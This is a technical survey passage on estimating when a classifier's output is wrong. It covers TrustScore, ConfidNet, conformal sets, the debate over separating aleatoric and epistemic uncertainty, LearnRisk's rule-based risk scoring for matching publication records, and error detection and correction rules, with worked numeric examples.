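TrustScore, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, does without the classifier's probabilities altogether. It needs only the predicted class and a set of labelled examples. First it removes the outliers from each class, meaning the examples that are furthest from their neighbours. For a new input it then computes

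TrustScore = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

Each distance is measured to the closest remaining example of the class. Suppose the classifier outputs "same paper" for a pair of records that lies 0.5 from the closest "same paper" example and 0.2 from the closest "different papers" example. The TrustScore is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A value below 1 means the pair is closer to a class the classifier did not choose, so the output may be wrong. If the classifier had output "different papers", the score would have been 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

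Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. This doesn't guarantee that the score predicts errors, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong on undated records.

The score also depends on whether distance is measured between the raw inputs or between a network's internal representations of them. It works best with few features, because distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Jiang and colleagues call their result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. Computing the score requires storing the labelled examples and searching them for every new input. To save time on the larger image datasets, Jiang and colleagues skipped the removal of outliers and compressed each representation to 20 numbers.

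### Predicting the probability of the true class

When a classifier is wrong, its confidence is the probability it gave to a wrong class. Corbière, Thome and colleagues argue in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) that it is better to use the probability the classifier gave to the *true* class. With *K* classes, the output must be right if this probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/*K*.

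Between these limits, the output can be right or wrong. Suppose a classifier chooses among "same paper", "revised version" and "different papers". If it gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the true class is "same paper", the output is right with 0.40 on the true class. If it gives them 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 and the true class is "revised version", the output is wrong even though the true class has 0.45. With two classes the limits coincide, so the probability of the true class would perfectly separate right outputs from wrong ones.

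Computing the probability the classifier gave to the true class requires the correct label, which nobody has when the classifier is in use. Corbière and colleagues therefore train a second network, ConfidNet, to predict this probability from the classifier's internal representation of the input. ConfidNet has five layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its training minimizes the squared difference between that number and the true-class probability, while the classifier stays fixed. A second stage also trains a copy of the classifier's earlier layers for this task.

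The main difficulty is a shortage of errors to learn from, since an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on its own training data. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on held-out data, but a held-out tenth of an easy dataset also contained few errors. For one small classifier of handwritten digits, the area under the precision–recall curve for errors fell from 57% to 33%. They also tried training the second network to predict only "right" or "wrong", which gave 48% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for predicting the probability. They suggest that the probability is a more informative target because it also reflects how close a correct output was to being wrong.

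ConfidNet adds little computation in use. In the paper that introduced it, ConfidNet ranked errors better than plain confidence and Monte Carlo dropout did. But when Jaeger and colleagues later compared many such scores under one protocol, plain confidence was the best overall.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction works with any classifier. It replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Suppose the set should contain the true class at least 90% of the time, and someone has labelled 99 pairs of records that the classifier did not train on. For each pair, they compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new pair, the set then contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If "same paper"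 has a probability of 0.88, the set contains only "same paper", but if it has 0.60, the set contains both classes.

The guarantee needs only exchangeability, which means that every order of the new pair and the 99 labelled ones is equally likely. The new pair's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or accurate, although a poor one will produce many sets that contain both classes.

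The 90% is an average over all pairs and doesn't apply to any particular one. The guarantee would still hold if the method covered every dated pair and missed a large share of the undated ones. Nor does it apply to the outputs that look certain, which are the sets with one class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets miss the true class and 400 sets contain both classes. A set with both classes can't miss, so all 100 misses are among the 600 sets with one class, and about 17% of those are wrong.

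Kalita and Singh (2026) point out in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that exchangeability can also fail under distribution shift, so a threshold set on the old data may be too low for the new data. They use the same ranking argument to certify that an image's label will stay the same under small changes such as slight blurring or rotation. Their rule limits how often an image both receives a certificate and changes its label. That limit held in all 84 of their test runs, though a label that stays the same can still be wrong.

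### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

The argument for the entropy decomposition assumes that its two parts measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this by computing both parts for twelve methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and comparing how the two parts ranked the same images. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 means identical rankings. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but the paper estimates that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

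Average entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that this estimate can be far off when data is limited. For example, five networks that have never seen a manuscript might all give 0.5, and the formula would count the full bit of entropy as noise even though more data would remove it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that average entropy measures noise exactly only if each model is perfectly calibrated.

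Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that part of the problem is arithmetic. When a small ensemble is confident, the formula must count most of the remaining doubt as noise, whatever its cause. Suppose an ensemble's average probability for "same paper" is 0.98, which makes the total uncertainty 0.14 bits. With fifty models, 49 could give a probability of 1 and the last a probability of 0, and all 0.14 bits would be mutual information. Five models cannot do this, because one model at 0 would lower the average to at most 0.80. Their mutual information is greatest when four give 1 and one gives 0.90, and even then it is only 0.05 bits, about a third of the total.

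Larger networks tend to be more confident, which makes this worse. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, mutual information's share of the total fell as the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, reaching about 20% for the largest. Adding more networks to the ensemble raised the share again. Christensen and colleagues caution that this limit is not the only cause of the decline. Pretraining may matter too. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found a correlation of 0.985 between estimated epistemic uncertainty and actual aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

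Wizgall and colleagues reply that such studies overstate the problem because the true uncertainties in their data are unknown. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the answers themselves, so they could calculate both kinds of uncertainty and compare them with estimates from 17 methods. The true uncertainties were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible answers. The estimates from an ensemble of neural networks were slightly less correlated, at 0.36. When Wizgall and colleagues also counted the model's systematic error as epistemic uncertainty, the correlation between the ensemble's estimates was 0.10 higher than the true correlation.

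This is good evidence that correlated estimates need not be bad, but it comes from models that predict numbers rather than classes. The quality of the estimates also varied by method. Their rank correlation with the true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

Others accept that the formula separates the two kinds badly and train a model to estimate each from its own data. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses one set of parameters that learns from the model's prediction errors and another that learns from ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement among annotators. On five datasets, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. The drawback is that each training case needs several people's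 opinions. In the related *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric estimate matched human disagreement only where the training data recorded it.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes dropping the two categories because researchers use them for too many different quantities. It instead starts from a decision and the loss that each possible error would cause, then asks how much a particular piece of new data would be expected to reduce that loss. In the catalogue, that means comparing the value of looking up a missing year with the value of labelling a hundred more manuscripts. This makes the question clearer, but answering it still requires a model to predict what the new data would show, and that model may be wrong.

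### What an auditor receives

The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty matters less to someone checking outputs than to someone improving the classifier. An auditor should look at a doubtful pair whether the doubt comes from noise or from limited training data. If the estimates separate the two well enough, knowing the type might still help the auditor decide what to do next, such as searching for the missing year or requesting more training data.

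The amount and type of uncertainty don't give the auditor a reason that can be checked against the records. *Not Just How Much, But Where* comes somewhat closer by dividing the mutual information among the classes to show which ones the models disagree about. TrustScore can point to the closest training example of another class, which the auditor could compare with the pair in question, but the distance doesn't show which features make the two similar. ConfidNet gives one number, and a conformal set is a list of classes. An auditor could have all of this information about the records dated 1998 and 2001 and still not know that the differing years were the reason to doubt the match.

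## The view that a risk model should be built from rules

LearnRisk, which Chen and colleagues built for record matching, includes the rule about differing years in its risk calculation. A reviewer can see why a pair has a high score by looking at the rules that raised it.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for training a separate model instead of relying on the classifier's probability. First, the probability is hard to interpret. A 0.90 for "same paper" doesn't show what in the two records led to it, and calibration only replaces it with another number. Second, classifiers don't learn to rank their errors. Training rewards a classifier for giving a high probability to the right class for each pair. Raising a correct output from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the log loss, but it doesn't help anyone find a wrong output at 0.995. Calibration doesn't help either, because it usually keeps the outputs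 in the same order. Chen and colleagues don't consider methods for explaining classifiers a substitute, because they give a person something to study but no score for sorting the outputs.

The second reason applies only to imperfect classifiers, since true probabilities would already rank the errors well. A risk model can do better only where the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate or where the risk model has information that the classifier lacked. LearnRisk may benefit from both. Its rules use comparisons that the classifier may not have used, and it is ideally trained on labelled pairs from the target workload, the data whose outputs someone wants to check. The classifier may have been trained on quite different data.

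### The Bayesian predecessor

LearnRisk grew out of earlier work by the same group. *r-HUMO* (2018) divides record pairs between a person and a machine so that the combined result reaches a required precision and recall, and it uses estimated risk to choose which pairs go to the person. *Improving Machine-based Entity Resolution with Limited Human Effort* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) addresses the more general problem of choosing a fixed number of outputs to check so that they include as many errors as possible.

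Their method starts from the classifier's probability and corrects it with evidence from pairs that a person has labelled. Each feature of a pair is a particular word appearing in both records or in only one. Suppose a new pair has three features, and a person has labelled another pair with the first two as "different papers". That label counts as an observation of 0 for the new pair, but the observation is incomplete because the labelled pair lacks the third feature. The method fills the gap with the share of matches among labelled pairs that have the third feature, say 0.3. With equal weights, the observation becomes (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15.

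Bayesian inference then combines the two sources. The new estimate of the match probability is

θ × (classifier's probability) + (1 − θ) × (average observation)

where θ is the degree of trust in the classifier, which someone sets in advance. If the classifier gives 0.90, the observations average 0.15 and θ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.75. The inference also produces a variance, which grows when the observations differ from one another or from the classifier's probability.

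The risk score is the conditional value at risk, which investors use to find the average loss in, say, the worst 20% of cases. Here the loss is the probability that the output is wrong, so the score is the average of that probability over the highest fifth of its estimated distribution. If two pairs have the same expected chance of error, the one with the more uncertain estimate therefore has the higher risk. A person checks the riskiest outputs, and the method then uses the new labels to recalculate the risk of the rest.

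Chen and colleagues later called this method StaticRisk. They objected that it cannot be trained, so its weights never adapt to the kinds of error a classifier makes on a particular workload. LearnRisk keeps the comparison with finance but replaces the word features with rules and learns a weight for each rule.

### Finding one-sided rules

LearnRisk begins by comparing the two records in each pair. Some of its measures capture similarity, such as the Jaccard index, which divides the number of author names that two lists share by the total number of distinct names across them. Others capture difference, such as the number of names that appear in only one list. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one record lists the authors Brinkhoff, Kriegel, Schneider and Seeger, and the other lists the same people without Schneider. The Jaccard index is 0.75, which suggests a match, but the difference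 count is 1, which suggests two different papers.

Other difference measures check whether the two author lists differ in length and whether one venue's name or abbreviation is not part of the other's, or count the distinctive words that appear in only one of the titles. Chen and colleagues defined 19 measures for the pairs from DBLP and Google Scholar, including 8 difference measures.

LearnRisk then turns the measures into one-sided rules, which let it use knowledge that is reliable in only one direction. For example, if the years differ, the pair is probably not a match, but if they are equal, the rule implies nothing. An ordinary labelling rule decides every case. It might label a pair "same paper" if the title similarity is above 0.9 and "different papers" otherwise. The year rule would work badly in this form, because it would have to label every pair with equal years "same paper".

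To find such rules, LearnRisk changes the way a decision tree grows. A decision tree divides the training pairs into two groups by setting a threshold on one measure, and then divides those groups again. The Gini value shows how mixed a group is:

G = 1 − (share of matches)² − (share of non-matches)²

It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture. An ordinary tree chooses the split with the lowest average Gini value, weighting the two groups by size. LearnRisk scores each group separately and counts only the better of the two:

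one-sided Gini index = the smaller of λ/*n* + (1 − λ)G for the two groups

Here *n* is the number of pairs in the group, and λ sets the balance between size and purity. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.2, which favours purity.

Here is an invented example with 100 training pairs, half of them matches:

| Split | First group | Second group | Ordinary Gini index | One-sided Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
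| A | 40 matches, 10 non-matches | 10 matches, 40 non-matches | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| B | 0 matches, 20 non-matches | 50 matches, 30 non-matches | 0.375 | 0.01 |

An ordinary tree selects split A, which sorts both groups fairly well. LearnRisk selects split B because it gives a rule without exceptions for 20 pairs. The remaining 80 pairs are mixed, but other rules can cover them.

The term λ/*n* discourages rules that cover only a few pairs. A lower index is better, so a group of 500 with ten exceptions, at 0.032, ranks above a pure group of 5, at 0.04. A pure group of 20 has an index of 0.01 and ranks above both. Size matters mainly among very small groups, where a lack of exceptions could easily be luck.

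After each split, LearnRisk keeps the pure group and continues splitting the mixed one. The conditions on the path from the top of the tree to a pure group form a possible rule, so later rules include the conditions of earlier splits. A later rule might be "If the years are equal but more than two author names appear in only one list, the papers are different." LearnRisk also starts a separate tree from each measure, which produces a forest.

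No rule has more than four conditions, which keeps the rules short enough to read and limits the computation. With *m* measures and at most *h* conditions, the work grows roughly as (2*m*)^*h*. For 19 measures, this expression is about 2 million with a limit of four conditions and 79 million with a limit of five.

A purity filter then removes any rule with too many exceptions, and each remaining rule must cover at least five training pairs. Because matches are rare, an unweighted search for pure groups would find mostly non-matches. LearnRisk therefore counts each match 1,000 times while it searches for rules that point to "same paper". It removes this extra weight before applying the purity filter, so the surviving rules are accurate on the unweighted data.

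A rule can contribute to a pair's risk only if the pair satisfies it, so Chen and colleagues used hundreds of rules in their experiments. They also gave a similar number of labelling rules to HoloClean, a data-cleaning program, which ranked errors less well than LearnRisk. This result fits their argument for one-sided rules but doesn't isolate the effect of using them, since the two programs also combine their rules differently.

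### Rules as stocks and pairs as portfolios

The second step combines the rules that apply to a pair. Chen and colleagues borrow the method from investment theory, treating each rule as a stock and each pair of records as a portfolio. A stock's return corresponds to the probability that a pair satisfying the rule is a match. This probability has an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ, because the rule may be more reliable for some pairs than for others. The portfolio also includes the classifier's output as a risk feature, with the classifier's probability of "same paper" as its expected value.

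If feature *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, the match probability of the whole pair has this mean and variance:

μ = sum of *w*ⱼ μⱼ

σ² = sum of *w*ⱼ² σⱼ²

Both sums include only the features that the pair has. LearnRisk models the match probability with a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1.

For the mean to be a probability, the weights have to add up to one for each pair, but the published formulas don't ensure this. In one of the paper's illustrations, the weight of the classifier's output lies between 10 and 11, which would turn a probability of 0.90 into a mean of more than 9. In the group's follow-up paper, *Adaptive Deep Learning for Entity Resolution by Risk Analysis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) correct this by dividing the weighted sum by the total weight of the rules that apply. They report that the classifier's output usually has a weight between 0.2 and 0.6. The weights in the example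 below are also shares of the total.

LearnRisk measures risk by the value at risk, which is the largest loss that remains after setting aside the worst outcomes, here the worst 10%. If the classifier outputs "same paper", the loss is one minus the match probability, so a low match probability is the bad case. If it outputs "different papers", the loss is the match probability itself:

risk of "same paper" = 1 − (10th percentile of the match probability)

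risk of "different papers" = 90th percentile of the match probability

In a normal distribution, these percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, so the risk is the expected chance of error plus 1.28σ, unless the cut-offs at 0 and 1 matter. The 1.28σ term penalizes uncertainty about that chance.

Consider again the records dated 1998 and 2001, which have similar titles and which the classifier labels "same paper". The numbers are invented:

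| Risk feature | Match probability | Standard deviation | Weight | Weight × chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Years differ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.384 |
| Titles similar | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Whole pair | 0.536 | 0.047 | 1.0 | 0.464 |

The mean match probability is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.536, so the expected chance of error is 0.464. The variance is 0.16 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.0016 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.00226, which gives a standard deviation of 0.047. Adding 1.28 standard deviations to the chance of error gives a risk of about 0.52. The classifier's confidence alone would have given 0.10. The predecessor's conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst 10% instead of taking the value at the 10% cutoff, would give about 0.55.

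The last column of the table shows where the doubt comes from. The year rule contributes 0.384 of the 0.464, or 83%. A reviewer could read something like this:

The classifier's output for this pair is "same paper", with a risk of 0.52. The output is doubtful because the years differ (1998 and 2001), and only 4% of training pairs with different years were the same paper. The similar titles support the output, since 80% of training pairs with similar titles were the same paper.

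The reviewer can then check whether one of the years is a typing error.

The 0.52 includes the penalty for uncertainty, so it is not the probability that the output is wrong. If the classifier had output "different papers" for the same records, the risk would have been 0.60, and the two risks add up to more than one. "Same paper" is still the safer label by this measure, even though its risk is high enough to put the pair near the top of a reviewer's list. A high risk is therefore a reason to check an output, but not necessarily to reverse it.

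Rules also let LearnRisk assign different risks to outputs with the same confidence. If no rule applied to another "same paper" output with a probability of 0.90, the classifier would receive all the weight. With the same standard deviation of 0.10, the output's risk would be 0.23, less than half that of the pair with differing years.

A drawback of the weighted average is that it cannot be more extreme than the most extreme rule, however many rules agree. If three rules each give a match probability of 4%, the average is also 4%, although their agreement reduces the standard deviation. If the rules were independent pieces of evidence, three of them together should make a match much less likely than one does.

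### Learning to rank errors

The third step sets the numbers that were assumed in the example. Each rule's match probability comes from the classifier's training data. If 500 training pairs have different years and 20 of them are matches, the expected value for "years differ" is 20/500, or 0.04. LearnRisk treats this number as prior knowledge and doesn't change it afterwards.

The risk model learns the weights and standard deviations from a separate set of labelled pairs. Ideally, Chen and colleagues would take these pairs from the target workload, but in practice they use validation data, which researchers already set aside for choosing among versions of a classifier. Using separate data also eases the shortage of errors that Corbière and colleagues faced when training ConfidNet.

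Each rule has one weight and one relative standard deviation, meaning the standard deviation divided by the expected value. In the example, this ratio is 1 for "years differ" and 0.125 for "titles similar". The classifier's output takes many different values, and learning a separate weight for each would require too much data. LearnRisk instead learns two numbers, α and β, that fix a whole curve of weights for the classifier's probability *x*:

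weight = β + 1 − e^(−(*x* − 0.5)² / (2α²))

The weight is lowest at 0.5 and rises towards 0 and 1, on the assumption that extreme probabilities are more informative. LearnRisk also groups similar outputs together and learns a relative standard deviation for each group. If a classifier is often wrong when its probability is around 0.9, training can give that group a larger spread and so a higher risk.

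The training method is pairwise learning to rank. It takes two outputs from the validation data with risks γ₁ and γ₂ and converts the difference into a probability that the first should rank higher:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(γ₁ − γ₂)))

The target for *q* is 1 if only the first output is wrong and 0 if only the second is. When both are right or both are wrong, the target is 0.5, which favours equal risks. The loss is the same log loss that classifiers use, with the target *t* in place of a class label:

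loss = −*t* ln *q* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *q*)

Suppose the output for the records dated 1998 and 2001 is wrong and has a risk of 0.52, while a correct output has a risk of 0.10. Then *q* is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. If the two risks were swapped, the loss would be 0.93. Gradient descent makes many small changes to the weights and standard deviations to reduce the total loss over all such comparisons. If the year rule mostly applies to wrong "same paper" outputs, raising its weight will separate them from the correct ones and reduce the loss.

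This objective is close to error AUROC. Error AUROC changes in jumps when two outputs swap places, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. The log loss changes smoothly and also depends on how far apart the two risks are. Because every risk lies between 0 and 1, the loss for comparing a wrong output with a right one cannot fall below 0.31, and training keeps pushing the two risks apart even when their order is already correct.

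Chen and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds and penalized large parameter values to limit overfitting. Perera, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2020 Paper*, used only 100 rounds and still came within 0.004 of every error AUROC they had reported for LearnRisk.

*Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (2023) describes a simpler way to build a risk model from rules. Its rules are limits that nearly all real cases fall within, such as a maximum width for a pedestrian in a street scene. A linear model uses the rules that an output violates to predict whether the output is wrong. The size of a rule's weight shows how closely violations of that rule are associated with errors. In an object-detection task, 92% of the outputs that violated one of the rules were errors.

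The linear model has to learn all its weights from outputs that are known to be right or wrong. LearnRisk needs those outputs only to learn its weights and standard deviations. Its rules describe the true class of a pair rather than whether the classifier is right, so LearnRisk can find the rules and estimate their match probabilities from ordinary training labels.

### Using risk to retrain the classifier

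A risk score can also help to correct the classifier. In their work on adaptive training, Chen and colleagues first train a classifier in the usual way and then use LearnRisk to estimate the risk of *both* possible labels for every unlabelled pair in the target workload. The classifier continues its training on these pairs with the loss

−(1 − risk of "same paper") × ln *g* − (1 − risk of "different papers") × ln(1 − *g*)

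where *g* is its probability of "same paper". For the records dated 1998 and 2001, the two risks are 0.52 and 0.60, and the loss is lowest when *g* is about 0.54. Retraining would therefore pull the classifier's probability down from 0.90 without changing the label. If the rule about similar titles had not applied, the best value would have been 0.47, and the label would have changed to "different papers". The method recalculates the risks after each round of training, because the classifier's outputs are among their inputs.

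The first round of retraining corrected 270 of 289 errors on a dataset that pairs records from two publication databases, DBLP and ACM, but made 39 of 7,130 correct outputs wrong. The largest gain came when a classifier trained on those records was used to match DBLP with Google Scholar. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 20% to 92%. However, the risk model learned from labels for a fifth of the target dataset, while the ordinary classifier used those labels only to choose its best version. Part of the gain may therefore come from the additional use of labels rather than the rules.

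The original LearnRisk paper also suggests using risk to decide which pairs a person should label next. In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues started with 128 labelled pairs and repeatedly added the 64 riskiest. The resulting classifier was better than classifiers trained on pairs chosen by low confidence or high entropy.

### Extending the method to many classes

Each of LearnRisk's rules points to one of two classes. *Adaptive Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction Via Misprediction Risk Analysis* (Gul, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MultiRisk, an extension of LearnRisk for a classifier that sorts microscope images of breast tissue into seven types, ranging from normal tissue to invasive carcinoma.

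MultiRisk pairs each image with each of the seven tissue classes. An image of invasive carcinoma produces one "match" pair with its true class and six "unmatch" pairs with the other classes. This restores the two-class form that one-sided rules need, and a single risk model can learn from all the pairs. The alternative is to build seven risk models, each of which distinguishes one tissue type from all the others. Gul and colleagues object that "all the others" would be a group of images with little in common, and that the two sides would be very unequal in size.

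Images don't have titles or years to compare, so the comparisons come from neural networks. Gul and colleagues trained several networks and used the best one as the classifier and the others' internal representations as descriptions of the images. From each network they selected the 200 numbers most informative about the class according to each of two statistical tests. They joined these numbers into one vector per image and computed two kinds of measure from it.

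The first measure is the image's distance from the centre of a class, a vector that represents the class's training images. The distance equals one minus the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the centre. If the vectors had only two numbers each, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be 0.96 and the distance 0.04. The second measure is how many of the image's five or seven nearest neighbours in the training data belong to the class.

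One-sided trees then produce rules such as these:

- If the distance to the class centre is at most 0.104, the image matches the class.
- If the distance is more than 0.359, it does not.
- If all five nearest neighbours belong to the class, the image matches it.
- If none of them do, it does not.

Neither of the first two rules applies to a distance between 0.104 and 0.359. If an image is very close to the centre of one class but the classifier assigned it to another, that label is probably wrong.

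MultiRisk also changes the weights. LearnRisk's variance formula assumes that the rules are independent, but many overlap. For instance, an image's seven nearest neighbours include its five nearest. Ignoring the overlap makes the combined estimate look too certain. Ten equally weighted rules, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, have a combined standard deviation of 0.03 if they are independent, but 0.10 if their errors are perfectly correlated.

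Gul and colleagues handle correlated features with an attention mechanism that calculates new weights for each image, so a feature can count for more in the images where it is informative. A small network layer scores each risk feature, and softmax converts the scores into weights.

This only partly solves the problem, because the variance formula still has no term for correlation between features. In the paper's own comparison, attention raised the error AUROC from 0.72 to 0.75 when the classifier's training images and the test images came from different datasets, but made no difference in the other two tests.

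The ranking step also changes, because each image now has a risk for every class. Comparing individual risks could favour images from classes with generally high scores, so MultiRisk compares two images class by class and gives a vote to the one with the higher value. The image with more votes ranks as riskier, and total risk decides ties. In an example from Gul and colleagues, one image has risks of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 for four classes, and another has 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The second image wins by two votes to one, although the largest single difference favours the first. Voting prevents one class from dominating the ranking, but it ignores how large the differences are. It improved error AUROC by one to two percentage points over ordinary pairwise comparison.

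To address the shortage of labelled images, MultiRisk also corrects the means and variances for differences in class size and applies Platt scaling with separate parameters for each class.

MultiRisk keeps the form of LearnRisk's rules, but its measures are harder for a reader to interpret. A pathologist cannot look at a slide and confirm that its distance to a class centre is 0.09, the way a librarian can look up the year of a paper. Gul and colleagues acknowledge that features from deep networks have limited interpretability, and suggest using methods from explainable AI to generate the risk features in future versions.

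## The view that logical rules should mark predictions as errors

LearnRisk uses a rule such as the one about differing years to adjust a risk score. Error detection and correction rules (EDCR) work more bluntly. If a rule applies, the system treats the output as an error and withdraws the label. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, illustrate them with a classifier that gives each car a brand and a country. A detection rule might be:

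"Toyota" is an error if the classifier also outputs "US".

In this set of labels Toyota belongs with Japan, so the two labels can't both be right. A correction rule then supplies a new label:

If the classifier outputs "Toyota" and "US", replace "Toyota" with "Dodge".

Each class has its own detection rule, which can list several conditions, any one of which is enough to withdraw the label. People propose conditions, and an algorithm selects from them. A condition can come from knowledge of the subject, such as a maximum plausible speed for a journey. It can also be a label from another level of a hierarchy, like the country in the car example, or the output of another model. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, regard an explanation of the error as a by-product of such rules, though a condition that accompanies errors does not necessarily cause them.

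An EDCR condition, unlike a LearnRisk rule, describes how often the classifier is wrong when it outputs a certain class and the condition holds. Researchers have mostly estimated this rate from the classifier's own training data, so they have few errors to work with, which is also a problem for ConfidNet.

### What a rule does to precision and recall

In this work, precision and recall usually describe a class, not the flags. Precision is the share of "Toyota" outputs that are right, and recall is the share of actual Toyotas that get that label. If the classifier outputs "Toyota" 1,000 times and is right 800 times, its precision is 0.80. If its recall is 0.70, the data contains about 1,143 Toyotas.

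Suppose the condition "US" holds for 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and 60 of those are wrong. Withdrawing all 100 leaves 900 outputs, of which 760 are right, so precision rises to 0.844. The rule also removes 40 correct labels, so recall falls by 0.035 to 0.665.

Shakarian and colleagues prove the general formulas:

precision gain = *s* / (1 − *s*) × (*c* − (1 − *P*))

recall loss = (1 − *c*) × *s* × *R* / *P*

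*P* and *R* are the class's original precision and recall. The support *s* is the share of the class's outputs that meet the condition, and the rule's confidence *c*, which is unrelated to the classifier's confidence, is the share of those outputs that are wrong. In the example, the formulas give 0.1/0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.044 and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7/0.8 = 0.035. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023) had proved similar results in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, and the newer proofs make clear that neither formula assumes that the condition and the errors are independent.

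The first formula also shows that precision improves if and only if *c* is greater than 1 − *P*, meaning that the classifier is wrong more often under the condition than it usually is for that class. This requirement is easy to meet. In the example, a condition with an error rate of 25% would meet it, but three quarters of the withdrawn labels would have been right, so precision would rise only to 0.806 and recall would fall by 0.066.

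Detection alone cannot raise recall, because it only removes labels. Even the better condition lowers the class's F1 score from 0.747 to 0.744.

### How an algorithm selects the conditions

DetRuleLearn, the algorithm that Xi and colleagues introduced, limits how much recall each class may lose. With a limit of 0.05, the rule for "Toyota" may withdraw up to 57 correct labels, or 5% of the 1,143 Toyotas. The algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the condition that most increases the number of errors caught. It skips any condition that would exceed the limit and stops when no remaining condition can be added within it.

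Testing every possible list soon becomes impractical, since 20 conditions already allow more than a million lists. The step-by-step search is a reasonable substitute because the number of caught errors is submodular, meaning that a condition never adds more to a list than it would to a shorter part of that list. If the "US" condition catches 60 errors and a second condition catches 50, of which 30 are the same, the second catches 50 by itself but adds only 20 after the first. The number of correct labels lost is also submodular, and for problems of this form there is a proven limit on how far the search can fall short of the best list.

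Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, object that DetRuleLearn optimizes the wrong quantity. It aims to improve the precision of the class, while the task is to find errors. They maximize the F1 score of the flags themselves:

error F1 = 2 × (errors caught) / (outputs flagged + all errors)

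For the "Toyota" rule, error F1 is 2 × 60 / (100 + 200) = 0.40. The algorithm adds conditions starting with those that create the fewest new flags per newly caught error, then keeps the list from the step where error F1 was highest. It doesn't need a recall limit, so recall isn't guaranteed to stay within one.

### When the data changes

A rule that works on one body of data may fail on another. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition *error detecting* if precision for the class is no higher when the condition holds than it is overall. A condition is *distribution invariant* if it is error detecting for every distribution in a given set, though it may be more useful for some than for others. If "Toyota" outputs that come with "US" remain wrong 60% of the time, marking them as errors will not lower precision for "Toyota" unless more than 60% of all "Toyota" outputs are wrong.

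Shakarian and colleagues expect contradictions between labels to be invariant, since "Toyota" and "US" remain incompatible wherever the photograph comes from. However, a contradiction only shows that at least one label is wrong. Suppose the country is wrong in 95 out of 100 such cases and the brand in the other 5. If "Toyota" is normally wrong 10% of the time, withdrawing it whenever "US" appears would lower its precision, because the withdrawn predictions are right 95% of the time. Using the contradiction to mark errors therefore still requires measuring which label is usually wrong.

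### Why correction is harder than detection

Detecting an error requires knowing only that a label is less reliable than usual, but correcting it requires a better label. Suppose the 100 cars that met the condition are 40 Toyotas, 35 Dodges and 25 Fords. "Toyota" is wrong for most of them but is still the best single guess. Changing all 100 labels to "Dodge" would leave 35 right instead of 40. If the classifier had already output "Dodge" 500 times and been right 400 times, the change would also lower precision for that class from 0.80 to 435/600, or 0.725.

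Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling cases can raise the precision of their new class only if the new label is right more often for those cases than for the cases already in the class. In the example, more than 80 of the 100 cars would have to be Dodges. The theorem does not cover overall accuracy. If 50 of the cars were Dodges and 40 were Toyotas, relabelling would make more outputs right but lower the precision for "Dodge".

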